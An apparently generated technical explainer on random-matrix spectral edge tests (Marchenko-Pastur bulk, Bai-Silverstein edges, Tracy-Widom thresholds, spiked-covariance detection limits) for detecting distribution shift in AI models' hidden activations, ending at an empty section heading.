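# Spectral edge tests for detecting distribution shift in the hidden activations of AI models

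## Hidden activations, covariance and the spectrum of pure noise

A spectral edge test is a statistical test for structure in high-dimensional data. It measures how much a batch of data vectors varies along the direction in which they vary most, and compares the result with the largest value that random noise would produce in a batch of the same size. That noise value comes from random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. One possible use is detecting distribution shift, which occurs when a deployed AI model starts receiving inputs unlike the ones its developers validated it on.

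Models get worse under distribution shift, often without any outward sign. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained an image classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another with matching classes. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. A drone operator doesn't have the correct labels needed to measure such a drop, so a monitor has to rely on what the model itself computes.

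### From activations to eigenvalues

For each image or token of text (a word or a piece of one), a layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers called the hidden activation. The vector's length is the dimension p. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, p is 4,096 (*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, 2026). Running 8,192 tokens through the model and recording one layer therefore gives n = 8,192 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

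The sample covariance matrix condenses such a window into a p × p table:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

Here xᵢ is the i-th activation vector and x̄ is the average of all n vectors. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two coordinates vary together. S estimates the population covariance Σ, the matrix that unlimited inputs from the same source would give. Most of the difficulty in spectral testing comes from the difference between S and Σ.

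An eigenvector of S is a direction v that S only stretches, so that Sv = λv, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix the eigenvalue has a concrete meaning: it is the variance of the data along v. If one pictures the activations as a cloud of points in p-dimensional space, the eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud and the eigenvalues are its squared widths. The largest eigenvalue λ₁ is the greatest variance that any direction at all can show. Added together, the eigenvalues give the total variance, which is why statisticians speak of the share of variance that a direction "explains". (Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the practice of keeping the directions with the largest shares.)

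Spectral tests are used in the hope that unfamiliar inputs will make the activations vary along some direction in which they varied little before, which would raise an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

### A stream, a batch and a single input

"Detecting distribution shift" covers three different problems, and a method for one may be useless for another.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation for detecting a shift in a stream of inputs. Under the null hypothesis, all observations come independently from one distribution P. Under the alternative, they come from P up to some unknown time τ* and from a different distribution Q afterwards. Two numbers describe a monitor: the average run length, which is the expected time until it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and the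 expected delay between a real change and the alarm. Zhou and colleagues also explain that a measure of change chosen in advance reacts quickly to the shift it was chosen for but may miss others. This trade-off applies to spectral tests that use the largest eigenvalue, since that measure is fixed in advance.

Testing a batch for shift is simpler. The test compares two finite collections, a reference sample from validation and a live window from use, to judge whether they come from the same distribution. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) contrasts this with streams, where the point at which a shift may have begun is not marked. Spectral edge tests naturally suit the batch setting because a covariance matrix needs many vectors. An operator can monitor a stream by running a batch test on successive windows, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm.

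A monitor looking for single odd inputs must judge each one alone. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this as a hypothesis test with a sample of one, which computes a score for the input and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold. A single activation vector has no useful spectrum, because its covariance around its own mean is zero. A long prompt gives one vector per token, so its tokens can serve as a window, though tokens from the same text are far from independent. Detectors of single inputs usually measure a distance instead of computing a spectrum. The monitor in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance from each incoming recording's activation vector to genuine training recordings and, separately, to known fakes. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where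 the reference data vary little.

Almansour and Tonguz ran batch and single-input detectors on the same image models. With windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, batch tests generally caught more shifts as the window grew. The single-image scores in the experiment above reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and had false-positive rates of 83% to 88% at a true-positive rate of 95%. These results can't be compared directly with the batch detection rates, which don't include how often the tests flag normal windows. Still, they fit the expected pattern that pooling many inputs makes a faint shift easier to detect, though the detector must wait for the window to fill.

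### Why equal variances give unequal eigenvalues

Suppose the data are pure noise, with independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and variance 1. Then Σ is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues equal 1, but the eigenvalues of S differ from 1. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a typical draw for p = 10 and n = 10, in which the smallest sample eigenvalue is 0.003 and the largest is 3.07. The sample variance therefore appears about a thousand times larger in one direction than in another, although the true variance is the same in every direction.

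Ten observations is a very small sample, so one might expect the effect to vanish with thousands. It does not vanish if p is in the thousands too. Take p = 4,096 and n = 8,192. Each off-diagonal entry of S ought to be 0 and instead comes out at around 1/√n, or 0.011, in one direction or the other. That is a small error, but there are nearly 17 million such entries. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared entries, so the errors add up as follows. The diagonal contributes about p. The off-diagonal entries contribute about p² × 1/n. Dividing by p gives the average squared eigenvalue:

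1 + p/n = 1 + γ

where γ = p/n is the aspect ratio. The average eigenvalue is still 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues around it is γ. With γ = 0.5 their standard deviation is 0.71. Errors of about 0.01 in the entries have become a spread of 0.71 in the eigenvalues.

If we pick a direction before looking at the data, the sample variance along it will be within a percent or two of 1, since its standard error is √(2/n) = 1/64. The top eigenvector is picked afterwards, as the direction with the largest sample variance in 4,096 dimensions. With so many directions to choose from, there will always be one along which noise alone produces a sample variance well above 1.

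### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The exact shape of the spread has been known since Marchenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices*, derived it while working on a question that grew out of the physics of disordered systems. Let the entries of the data be independent with mean 0 and variance σ², and let p and n grow together so that p/n approaches γ. The histogram of the eigenvalues of S then settles on a fixed curve with density

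f(x) = √((b₊ − x)(x − b₋)) / (2πγσ²x) for b₋ ≤ x ≤ b₊

and zero density elsewhere on the positive axis. The end points are

b₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)².

The interval between them is the bulk, and b₊ is the edge that gives the test its name. When p exceeds n there is an extra piece. A set of n vectors can span at most n directions, so S has no variance at all in the remaining p − n, and a fraction 1 − 1/γ of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. (Marchenko and Pastur worked with the ratio n/p, so their formulas look inverted.)

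The Marchenko-Pastur law also holds for non-Gaussian data. Marchenko and Pastur imposed conditions on fourth moments and proved convergence in probability. In *On the Empirical Distribution of Eigenvalues*, Silverstein and Bai later proved convergence with probability one for independent, identically distributed entries, requiring only finite variance. The main assumption is independence, which real activations violate.

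For p = 4,096, n = 8,192 and σ² = 1, the square root of γ is 0.707 and the bulk runs from 0.086 to 2.914. The sample variance is therefore about 34 times as large in the noisiest direction as in the quietest, although the true variance is the same in every direction. The edges depend on p and n only through the ratio p/n, so smaller problems with the same ratio have the same bulk. A plot in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows a single random draw with p = 500 and n = 1,000 filling the same interval. Changing n while keeping p at 4,096 gives the following.

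| Vectors in window, n | γ | Bulk of non-zero eigenvalues | Zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 3.343 to 14.657 | 3,584 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.172 to 5.828 | 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 4 | none |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.914 | none |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | none |
| 65,536 | 0.0625 | 0.563 to 1.563 | none |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | none |

(Subtracting the sample mean costs one direction, so for n up to 4,096 the true count of zeros is higher by one.)

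The width of the bulk is 4σ²√γ, so halving it takes four times as many vectors. Even with a hundred vectors per dimension, noise alone produces eigenvalues up to 1.21. The top row is a realistic case. ResNet-18, one of the classifiers in the aerial-photograph study, computes 512 numbers per image just before its final layer. The largest window that Almansour and Tonguz tried was 64 images, which gives γ = 8.

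Eigenvalues near the lower edge also distort the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. At γ = 0.5, an eigenvalue at the lower edge is 0.086, so its inverse is 11.7 instead of the correct value of 1. To make the inverse more stable, the deepfake monitor shrinks the estimated covariance towards one with equal variance in all directions.

### The naive test

All of this suggests a simple rule: raise an alarm if

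λ₁ > σ²(1 + √γ)².

In the example, one records 8,192 activation vectors, subtracts their mean, scales them so that the noise variance is 1, and computes the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. An eigenvalue above 2.914 raises an alarm. The rule needs no labels and no examples of bad inputs. It also needs little compute, because iterative methods find the largest eigenvalue without computing the other 4,095.

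As it stands, the rule has no known false-alarm rate. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes proportions of eigenvalues, and *Mathematics of Data Science* notes in a footnote that it would still hold if a few eigenvalues lay outside the bulk. For Gaussian noise of equal variance, other theorems rule out such outliers in the limit, but any real window is finite, and its largest eigenvalue falls slightly above or below the edge. The Tracy-Widom law describes this fluctuation. Johnstone applies it to an example with p = n = 10, where the edge is 4 and the largest observed eigenvalue is 4.25. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise would exceed 4.25 about 6% of the time, so by the customary 5% standard the observation is not evidence of structure.

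The formula also assumes that all the noise variances are equal. *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) gives an example in which the true eigenvalues are evenly spaced from 5 to 25, but the sample eigenvalues range from below 1 to above 50. Noise with unequal variances needs a different edge, which later theorems provide.

The edge also depends on the noise variance σ², which has to be estimated. The average eigenvalue is the obvious choice, and it works well if everything is noise. But if a single direction holds 93% of the variance, the average eigenvalue is about 14 times the average variance of the remaining directions, and the edge computed from it is too high by the same factor.

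### "Not noise" and "changed since validation"

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for Pythia-160M, a small open language model with p = 768, from 65,705 activations on 88 articles. In the model's middle layers, the top direction holds between 92% and 93% of the variance, although nothing was wrong with the model or the articles. That direction's eigenvalue is more than 700 times the average, whereas the edge for noise with that p and n is 1.23 times the average.

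In three untrained copies of the same network, with random weights, the top direction holds only about 4% to 5% of the variance. Even 4% is some 30 times the average eigenvalue and far above the edge of the pure-noise spectrum, so pure noise is a poor description of a language model's activations on English text even before training. The excess is already present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer acts on them. It therefore probably comes from the text, because common words recur and each recurrence repeats the same vector.

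Larger models are similar. *Functional Subspace* reports that 30 directions account for 40% to 90% of the variability in the activations of six language models with widths around 5,000, after rescaling every vector to the same length. In the p = 4,096 example, 30 noise eigenvalues could hold at most about 2% of the variance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that, over 4,096 tokens, what individual layers of a Llama model add to the running activation is concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. There γ = 1, so sampling error alone makes the spectrum very uneven, but in pure noise it would still take about half of all directions to reach 90% of the variance.

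There are two null hypotheses to distinguish. The "pure noise" null is Σ = σ²I, meaning the activations have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The "no change" null is Σ(live) = Σ(reference), meaning the live window has the same covariance as the validation data, whatever that covariance is. The Marchenko-Pastur edge tests the pure-noise null, but a monitoring team wants to test the no-change null.

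The pure-noise null is the right one for some purposes. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the Marchenko-Pastur bulk "a calibrated reference for noise-like activations" and treats eigenvalues beyond it as signal, which makes sense for deciding which directions a compressed model should keep. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses the Marchenko-Pastur law in the same way, while acknowledging that deep networks "rarely behave like pure noise". The same comparison fails as a shift alarm because it would go off on the validation data and on every window afterwards.

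The test can also miss a real change. Suppose the reference activations have variance 51 along a direction u and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to it, and a shift moves the large variance to a different direction w. The eigenvalues do not change, even though the model is now doing something quite different. If the shift instead adds the same vector to every activation, subtracting the mean removes it before the covariance is computed. A shift that makes the activations less varied lowers the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and a test for large values cannot detect that.

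The natural fix is to use the reference sample to rescale the live activations, so that unchanged data would have variance 1 in every direction. The moved direction w would then stand out with a variance of about 51, and equal-variance noise would again be a sensible baseline. But the rescaling requires the reference covariance, which is also estimated from a finite number of vectors, so its eigenvalues have the same spread.

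## Where the noise spectrum ends: the Bai-Silverstein theorems and the Tracy-Widom law

If the rescaling is imperfect, the live activations will have unequal variances even when nothing has changed. A usable test therefore needs an edge calculated for noise with unequal variances, and some assurance that noise eigenvalues stay below it. The Marchenko-Pastur law cannot give that assurance, even for equal variances, because it describes only the limiting proportion of eigenvalues in each range. If the number of noise eigenvalues above the edge grew only as √p (64 at p = 4,096), their share of the histogram would shrink to zero as p increased, and the limiting curve would be the same wherever they lay.

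A real change can also leave the limiting histogram unchanged. Bai and Silverstein (1998), in *No Eigenvalues Outside the Support of the Limiting Spectral Distribution*, use a lemma which implies that adding any amount of variance along a single direction moves the share of eigenvalues below any given value by at most 1/p, which vanishes as p grows. A spectral edge test is meant to detect this kind of change, so it has to use individual eigenvalues and needs theorems about them.

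### Ruling out stray eigenvalues

For noise of equal variance, Yin, Bai and Krishnaiah (1988), in *On the limit of the largest eigenvalue*, closed the gap. If the entries of the data are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0, variance σ² and a finite fourth moment (the average of x⁴), then λ₁ converges to σ²(1 + √γ)² with probability one. Bai and Yin, in *Limit of the Smallest Eigenvalue of a Large Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrix*, proved the matching result for the lower edge. The bulk needs only a finite variance, so the edge is the more fragile of the two. Nor is there a way around the fourth moment: without it, λ₁ does not converge to the edge at all. (Activations may well violate this condition, which is a subject for later.)

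Bai and Silverstein extended the result to noise with any population covariance Σ. In their model each data vector is Σ^{1/2}u, where u is a vector of p independent random numbers and the matrix Σ^{1/2} mixes them so that the result has covariance Σ. Gaussian data with mean zero always have this form. Other data may not. The theorem assumes the following:

- The entries of u are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment.
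- p and n grow together, and p/n approaches a positive number γ.
- The distribution of the population eigenvalues approaches a fixed distribution H.
- The largest population eigenvalue stays bounded as p grows.

The histogram of the sample eigenvalues then converges to a curve that depends only on γ and H. When all the variances are equal, this is the Marchenko-Pastur curve. For any closed interval of positive numbers outside the curve's support, with probability one, no sample eigenvalue falls in the interval once p and n are large enough.

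An interval is "clear of the curve" only if it lies inside an open gap in both the curve computed from the limit H and the curve computed from the actual population eigenvalues at each size p. (The 1998 paper left out the words about an open gap, which Bai and Silverstein restored a year later.) One population eigenvalue far above the others has no effect on H, but it can add a small separate piece to the finite-p curve. The theorem therefore allows outliers that Σ accounts for, which matters when interpreting an alarm. A corollary covers the case without outliers. If the largest population eigenvalue converges to the top of H, then λ₁ converges to the edge.

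A spectral edge test is based on the contrapositive of this result. If an eigenvalue lies well beyond the edge in a large enough window, either some direction has more variance than H allows for, or the data break the assumptions. With activations, the second explanation deserves as much consideration as the first.

The proof detects a single stray eigenvalue using the Stieltjes transform, which is the average of 1/(λ − z) over all p eigenvalues λ, with z = x + iv a complex number slightly off the real line. As x varies, the imaginary part traces a blurred histogram of the eigenvalues, with v setting the width of the blur. An eigenvalue at x adds 1/(pv) to the imaginary part. If v is fixed, that contribution vanishes as p grows, so ordinary convergence of the transform can't rule out a stray eigenvalue. Bai and Silverstein therefore let v shrink as n grows. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2023) follow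 the same route in *No Eigenvalues Outside the Support of the Limiting Spectral Distribution* and state the rate they need to detect even one stray eigenvalue: the gap between the actual and predicted transforms must shrink faster than 1/(nv).

The 2023 theorem also covers data made of a fixed matrix plus noise, so each vector can have its own mean, and the noise entries no longer need identical distributions. This describes activations somewhat better, since part of each token's vector depends on which token it is. However, the theorem requires the fixed part and the noise to have the same principal axes. *Local Laws and Edge Universality for Noncentral Sample Covariance Matrices* (Hu, Hu and Bai, 2026) drops this requirement for results near the edge, but assumes that all moments of the noise are finite.

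### Computing the edge

A monitor can use these results only if we can compute where the curve ends. The curve has an explicit formula in only a few cases, but its edge is much easier to find. Marchenko and Pastur outlined a method in 1967, and Silverstein and Choi gave the full proof in *Analysis of the Limiting Spectral Distribution of Large Dimensional Random Matrices*.

Take a real number x outside the region that the eigenvalues occupy, and let m(x) be the average of 1/(λ − x). (The average runs over the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of inner products between data vectors, divided by n. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of S.) The slope of m is the average of 1/(λ − x)², which is positive. So m increases on every interval free of eigenvalues, and its inverse function must increase there too. The inverse, unlike m, has an explicit formula:

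x = −1/m + γ ∫ t/(1 + tm) dH(t)

The integral is an average over the population eigenvalues t. Silverstein and Choi also proved the converse, that x lies outside the spectrum wherever this formula increases with m. We can therefore find the spectrum by plotting the formula and removing all the values of x that it takes on the stretches where it rises.

For the upper edge, substitute m = −1/s. The first term becomes s and the fraction becomes st/(s − t), which gives

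z(s) = s(1 + γ ∫ t/(s − t) dH(t)), for s above the largest t.

Here s is on the scale of population variances and z(s) is on the scale of sample eigenvalues. For very large s, z(s) is large as well. As s comes down towards the largest population eigenvalue, the fraction t/(s − t) blows up and z(s) climbs again. In between it has a single minimum, and that minimum is the edge. The slope is

z′(s) = 1 − γ ∫ t²/(s − t)² dH(t),

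so one solves z′(s) = 0 for s and puts the answer back into z(s). The integral falls steadily as s grows, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the solution quickly, even with 4,096 different population eigenvalues. When all variances equal σ², the solution is s = σ²(1 + √γ), and z(s) comes to σ²(1 + √γ)², as it should.

Now consider 4,096 features that come in 2,048 pairs. Every feature has variance 2.5, the two members of a pair have correlation 0.6, and different pairs are unrelated. Each pair contributes population eigenvalues of 2.5 × 1.6 = 4 and 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 4. With γ = 0.5 the condition z′(s) = 0 reads

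¼ [1/(s − 1)² + 16/(s − 4)²] = 1.

The left side is 4.02 at s = 5 and 0.26 at s = 8, and it equals 1 at s ≈ 6.01. The edge is then

6.01 × (1 + ¼ [1/5.01 + 4/2.01]) ≈ 9.30.

The naive test takes the average eigenvalue, 2.5, as the noise variance and puts the edge at 2.5 × 2.914 = 7.29. In a window of 8,192 ordinary vectors, roughly 200 of the 4,096 sample eigenvalues will lie above that edge, so correlation between features is enough to cause a false alarm in every window. Standardizing each feature would not help, since the features already have equal variances.

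How far the edge moves depends on how unevenly the directions share the variance. At γ = 0.5 the recipe gives:

| Population eigenvalues | Edge, as a multiple of their mean |
|---|---|
| All equal | 2.91 |
| Half 1, half 2 | 3.25 |
| Half 1, half 4 | 3.72 |
| Half 1, half 16 | 4.27 |
| Nine-tenths 1, one-tenth 10 | 8.14 |

Moderate differences in variance across directions do relatively little harm. Concentrating the variance in a few directions does much more, and measurements on language models show this concentration. The recipe also assumes that H is known, but in practice one has to estimate it from the reference sample, which introduces further error.

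### Counting eigenvalues on each side of a gap

The formula also locates gaps inside the spectrum when it is applied between population eigenvalues. Bai and Silverstein's 1998 paper has an example with γ = 0.1 in which 20% of the population eigenvalues are 1, 40% are 3 and 40% are 10. The formula gives three bands for the sample spectrum: 0.65 to 1.18, 1.83 to 4.12, and 6.61 to 14.58.

Under the same assumptions, Bai and Silverstein (1999), in *Exact Separation of Eigenvalues of Large Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices*, proved that every gap in the sample spectrum corresponds to a gap in the population spectrum, with the same number of eigenvalues above it in both for all large n. If the example had p = 1,000 and n = 10,000, we would expect exactly 400 sample eigenvalues in the top band, whereas the Marchenko-Pastur type of result gives only "about 40%". The one exception is the lowest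 band when p exceeds n, where the counts differ because p − n of the sample eigenvalues are zero, which leaves the smallest population eigenvalues without counterparts.

The problem behind this work came from antenna arrays, where an engineer wants to know how many sources are transmitting. Estimating the whole covariance matrix accurately would take too many samples, but exact separation shows that the engineer needs only enough samples for the spectrum to split. In the paired-feature example, 8,192 vectors are too few, and the eigenvalues at 1 and 4 produce a single bulk from 0.12 to 9.30. The bulk splits once γ falls below about 0.41, which takes about 9,900 vectors. In theory, 2,048 eigenvalues then lie on each side of the gap, although many of them are still far from 1 or 4. An operator who sees a clean gap can therefore trust the number of eigenvalues above it with far fewer vectors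 than it would take to trust their sizes.

### How far the largest eigenvalue strays from the edge

To set an alarm threshold, one also needs the distribution of the largest eigenvalue around the edge in a finite window. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, found it for independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. With the sample covariance divided by n, as here, the centre and scale are

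μ = (√(n−1) + √p)² / n

σ_TW = (√(n−1) + √p) (1/√(n−1) + 1/√p)^{1/3} / n

and (λ₁ − μ)/σ_TW converges to the Tracy-Widom law of order 1. The mathematicians Craig Tracy and Harold Widom had discovered this law in a different setting, as the limit for the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise. Its distribution function is

F₁(x) = exp(−½ ∫ₓ^∞ [q(y) + (y − x)q(y)²] dy),

where q solves the differential equation q″ = yq + 2q³ and behaves like the Airy function, a standard special function, for large y. Nobody evaluates this by hand. Software treats it as one more tabulated curve, like the normal distribution. Its mean is −1.21 and its standard deviation 1.27, and it is lopsided, with a longer tail on the right. It exceeds 0.45 with probability 10%, 0.98 with probability 5% and 2.02 with probability 1%.

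For p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the centre is 2.914 and the scale is about 0.0056. The 5% alarm level is 2.914 + 0.98 × 0.0056, or about 2.920, and the 1% level is about 2.925. The naive rule, which sets off an alarm at the bare edge of 2.914, performs poorly even in the case most favourable to it, pure noise. About 80% of the Tracy-Widom distribution lies below the centre, so the rule would give a false alarm in nearly one window in five. Raising the threshold by 0.2%, to 2.920, cuts that to one in twenty.

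The largest eigenvalue fluctuates less than the sample variance along a direction chosen in advance. Its standard deviation is 0.007, against 0.016 for the sample variance, even though the eigenvalue is almost three times as large. Johnstone's later survey attributes this to repulsion between eigenvalues. Their joint probability density contains the differences between every pair, so two eigenvalues are rarely very close and they constrain one another's positions. Independent numbers have no such constraint, so the maximum of 4,096 of them would behave quite differently.

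Johnstone's 2001 paper also gives a quick argument for the size of the fluctuations. Near the edge, the density of eigenvalues falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the edge, which Silverstein and Choi established for most populations. The share of eigenvalues within a distance d of the edge is then proportional to d^{3/2}. The largest eigenvalue sits roughly where that share is 1/p, so its distance from the edge shrinks as p^{−2/3}. Making both p and n eight times larger reduces the fluctuations by a factor of four.

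For Gaussian noise of equal variance, the Tracy-Widom threshold is very reliable even at finite sizes. Johnstone drew 10,000 random matrices at each of several sizes and counted how often the scaled largest eigenvalue stayed below 0.98, which should happen 95% of the time under the limit law. The share was 94.8% with p = n = 5, 95.0% with p = n = 100, and 95.7% with 100 variables and 400 observations. The agreement in the left tail is much worse for the smallest matrices, but an alarm for large eigenvalues doesn't use that tail. The survey recommends replacing n − 1 and p in the formulas with n − ½ and p − ½, which should reduce the error from order p^{−1/3} to order p^{−2/3}. At p = 4,096, this changes the centre only in the fifth decimal place.

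### Thresholds for correlated features

Lee and Schnelli (2014), in *Tracy-Widom Distribution for the Largest Eigenvalue of Real Sample Covariance Matrices*, extended the law to unequal variances. The limiting distribution stays the same, and only the centre and scale change. The centre is the edge z(s) from the recipe. The scale, rewritten in terms of the same s, is

s (1 + γ ∫ (t/(s − t))³ dH(t))^{1/3} / n^{2/3}.

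In the paired-feature example with n = 8,192, this comes to 0.021, so the 5% alarm level is 9.300 + 0.98 × 0.021, or about 9.32. The equal-variance formula gives 7.30. The difference is over 140 times that formula's own scale, so changing the significance level cannot correct the equal-variance test.

Lee and Schnelli's theorem covers Gaussian data with any correlations, and non-Gaussian data if the features are uncorrelated and their tails fall off fast enough. For correlated non-Gaussian data, they rely on universality theorems, which show that the distribution of the individual entries has no effect in the limit. *Universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance matrices with general population* (2013) contains such a theorem for a broad class of covariances.

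All of these results assume that each vector is a linear mixture of independent numbers, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a neural network's activations. Chen and Lyu (2026) use a weaker assumption in *Tracy-Widom law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic form concentration*. The coordinates of a vector q may depend on each other, provided that qᵀAq stays close to its average for every fixed symmetric matrix A. The permitted deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of A's squared entries.

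One consequence is that all the vectors must have nearly the same length, which is easy to check on real activations. Let A be the identity matrix, so that qᵀAq is the squared length of the vector. If the activations have been rescaled to variance 1 in every direction, the average squared length is 4,096, and the typical deviation can be no more than a modest multiple of √4,096 = 64, which is 1.6% of the average. The theorem doesn't apply if some tokens produce vectors 30% longer than others. It also requires the vectors to be independent of each other, and vectors from the same text are not.

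Lee and Schnelli's theorem also requires the largest eigenvalue of Σ to stay below s by a fixed proportion as p and n grow, a condition that raw activations are likely to fail. In the paired-feature example, the ratio of that eigenvalue to s is 4/6.01, or 0.67, which is well below 1. In Pythia-160M, however, over 90% of the variance lies in one direction. When one eigenvalue dominates like this, s is only about 1 + 1/√n times that eigenvalue. With the 65,705 activations in that study, the ratio is 0.996, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The largest sample eigenvalue then reflects the variance of that one direction, and the Tracy-Widom law does not usefully describe it.

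Johnstone (2001) handles a few dominant directions by setting aside the top r eigenvalues and comparing the next one with the Tracy-Widom threshold for p − r dimensions. At least for Gaussian data in which all the other variances are equal, this comparison is conservative: it gives false alarms less often than its nominal rate. He applied it to 162 recordings of a speech sound, each with 256 measurements, whose spectrum showed three obviously large eigenvalues. The fourth was 3,447, against a 99th percentile of 1,768 for noise, and the same method also flagged the fifth through twelfth. Johnstone correctly concluded that the variances were not all equal. The result does not establish that there are nine more real components, because correlated background noise with no distinct components would also produce it, and the test cannot distinguish the two unless H is known.

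Lee and Schnelli describe a statistic that avoids H altogether:

R = (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₂ − λ₃).

Changing the centre shifts all three eigenvalues by the same amount, and changing the scale multiplies their differences by the same factor, so neither affects R. Under the null hypothesis, the limiting distribution of R is the same for every covariance that meets their conditions, and one can tabulate it by simulation. The proof they cite is for complex-valued data, but they expect the same result for real data. A new direction of high variance would pull λ₁ away from the others and make R large. But a model with one dominant direction would also give a large R on its validation data, and a shift that raised the top three eigenvalues by the same amount would leave R unchanged.

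## How large a change must be to leave the noise spectrum

The Tracy-Widom threshold controls a test's false alarm rate. The test's chance of detecting a real change rises sharply once the change adds more than a definite amount of variance. Below that amount, extra variance in one direction leaves the largest eigenvalue where it would be with noise alone.

### One new direction of variance

The usual model for this problem also comes from Johnstone's 2001 paper. In the spiked model, all population eigenvalues equal 1 except for a few, called spikes. With a single spike ℓ along a unit vector v, the population covariance is

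Σ = I + (ℓ − 1)vvᵀ.

Activations follow this model if each one is noise of variance 1 plus v times a random number with variance ℓ − 1. The monitor isn't given v in advance.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, solved the model for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that real data have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein (2006), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, confirmed this for real data, Gaussian or not, provided that the independent entries behind the data have a finite fourth moment. As p and n grow together:

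- if ℓ ≤ 1 + √γ, then λ₁ converges to the edge, (1 + √γ)²;
- if ℓ > 1 + √γ, then λ₁ converges to ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), which lies above the edge.

The top eigenvector changes at the same point. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, studied this for Gaussian data. Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the top sample eigenvector and v (the squared cosine of the angle between them) converges to

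(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

Below the threshold it converges to 0, so the top eigenvector carries no usable information about v. For γ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.707 and the formulas give:

| Population variance ℓ | Limit of λ₁ | Squared overlap with v |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.914 (the edge) | 0 |
| 1.707 | 2.914 (the edge) | 0 |
| 1.8 | 2.925 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.58 |
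| 4 | 4.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10.56 | 0.94 |

The outlier eigenvalue is always larger than the variance that produced it. At ℓ = 2.5, the top eigenvector is still about 40 degrees from v, so it gives an engineer only a rough indication of what changed.

Baik and Silverstein checked the limits by simulation. At γ = 0.5, the theory predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67 for spikes of 3 and 4. A Gaussian sample with p = 1,000 gave 3.78 and 4.59, and a sample whose entries were all +1 or −1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. Detection was harder at γ = 2, where a spike of 3 should produce an outlier at 6. In the Gaussian sample the outlier was at 5.852, above the edge of 5.828 but slightly below the 5% alarm level for that window, which is about 5.854. A direction with three times the normal variance would therefore not have raised an alarm.

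### How sharp the threshold is in a real window

In a finite window the transition is more gradual. An outlier's distance above the edge is

(ℓ − 1 − √γ)² / (ℓ − 1),

which grows only as the square of the excess over the threshold. In the standing example of p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the 5% alarm level is 2.920, and the predicted outlier doesn't reach it until ℓ is about 1.77.

Above the threshold, the outlier is approximately normally distributed, and its spread shrinks as 1/√n instead of the n^{−2/3} of a noise eigenvalue. Paul proved this for real Gaussian data, and *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008) treats data that need not be Gaussian. In the Gaussian case, the standard deviation is ℓ√(2(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²)/n). At ℓ = 1.9, the outlier is centred at 2.956 with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the test detects it about 97% of the time. At ℓ = 2.5,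 it is centred 12 standard deviations above the alarm level.

One can also turn the threshold into a sample size. The condition ℓ > 1 + √γ is the same as

n > p/(ℓ − 1)²,

so halving the extra variance takes four times as many vectors. With p = 4,096, detecting a direction whose variance has doubled takes more than 4,096 vectors. A 10% increase takes more than 409,600.

Most of this loss of sensitivity comes from not knowing the direction of the change in advance. If the operator had chosen the direction v beforehand, a rise in variance along it from 1 to 1.5 would stand out by 32 standard errors with 8,192 vectors. The same rise does not change the limit of the largest sample eigenvalue, λ₁.

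The threshold explains a puzzle in finance that Johnstone recounts in his survey. In 1989 Stephen Brown simulated stock returns driven by four common factors, using realistic parameters, and found that principal component analysis could not recover them all. Matthew Harding later showed that three of the factors fell below the threshold. In Johnstone's version, with 200 stocks and 80 time periods, each of the three has 2.1 times the noise variance, which is below the threshold of 2.6.

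### Where the threshold comes from

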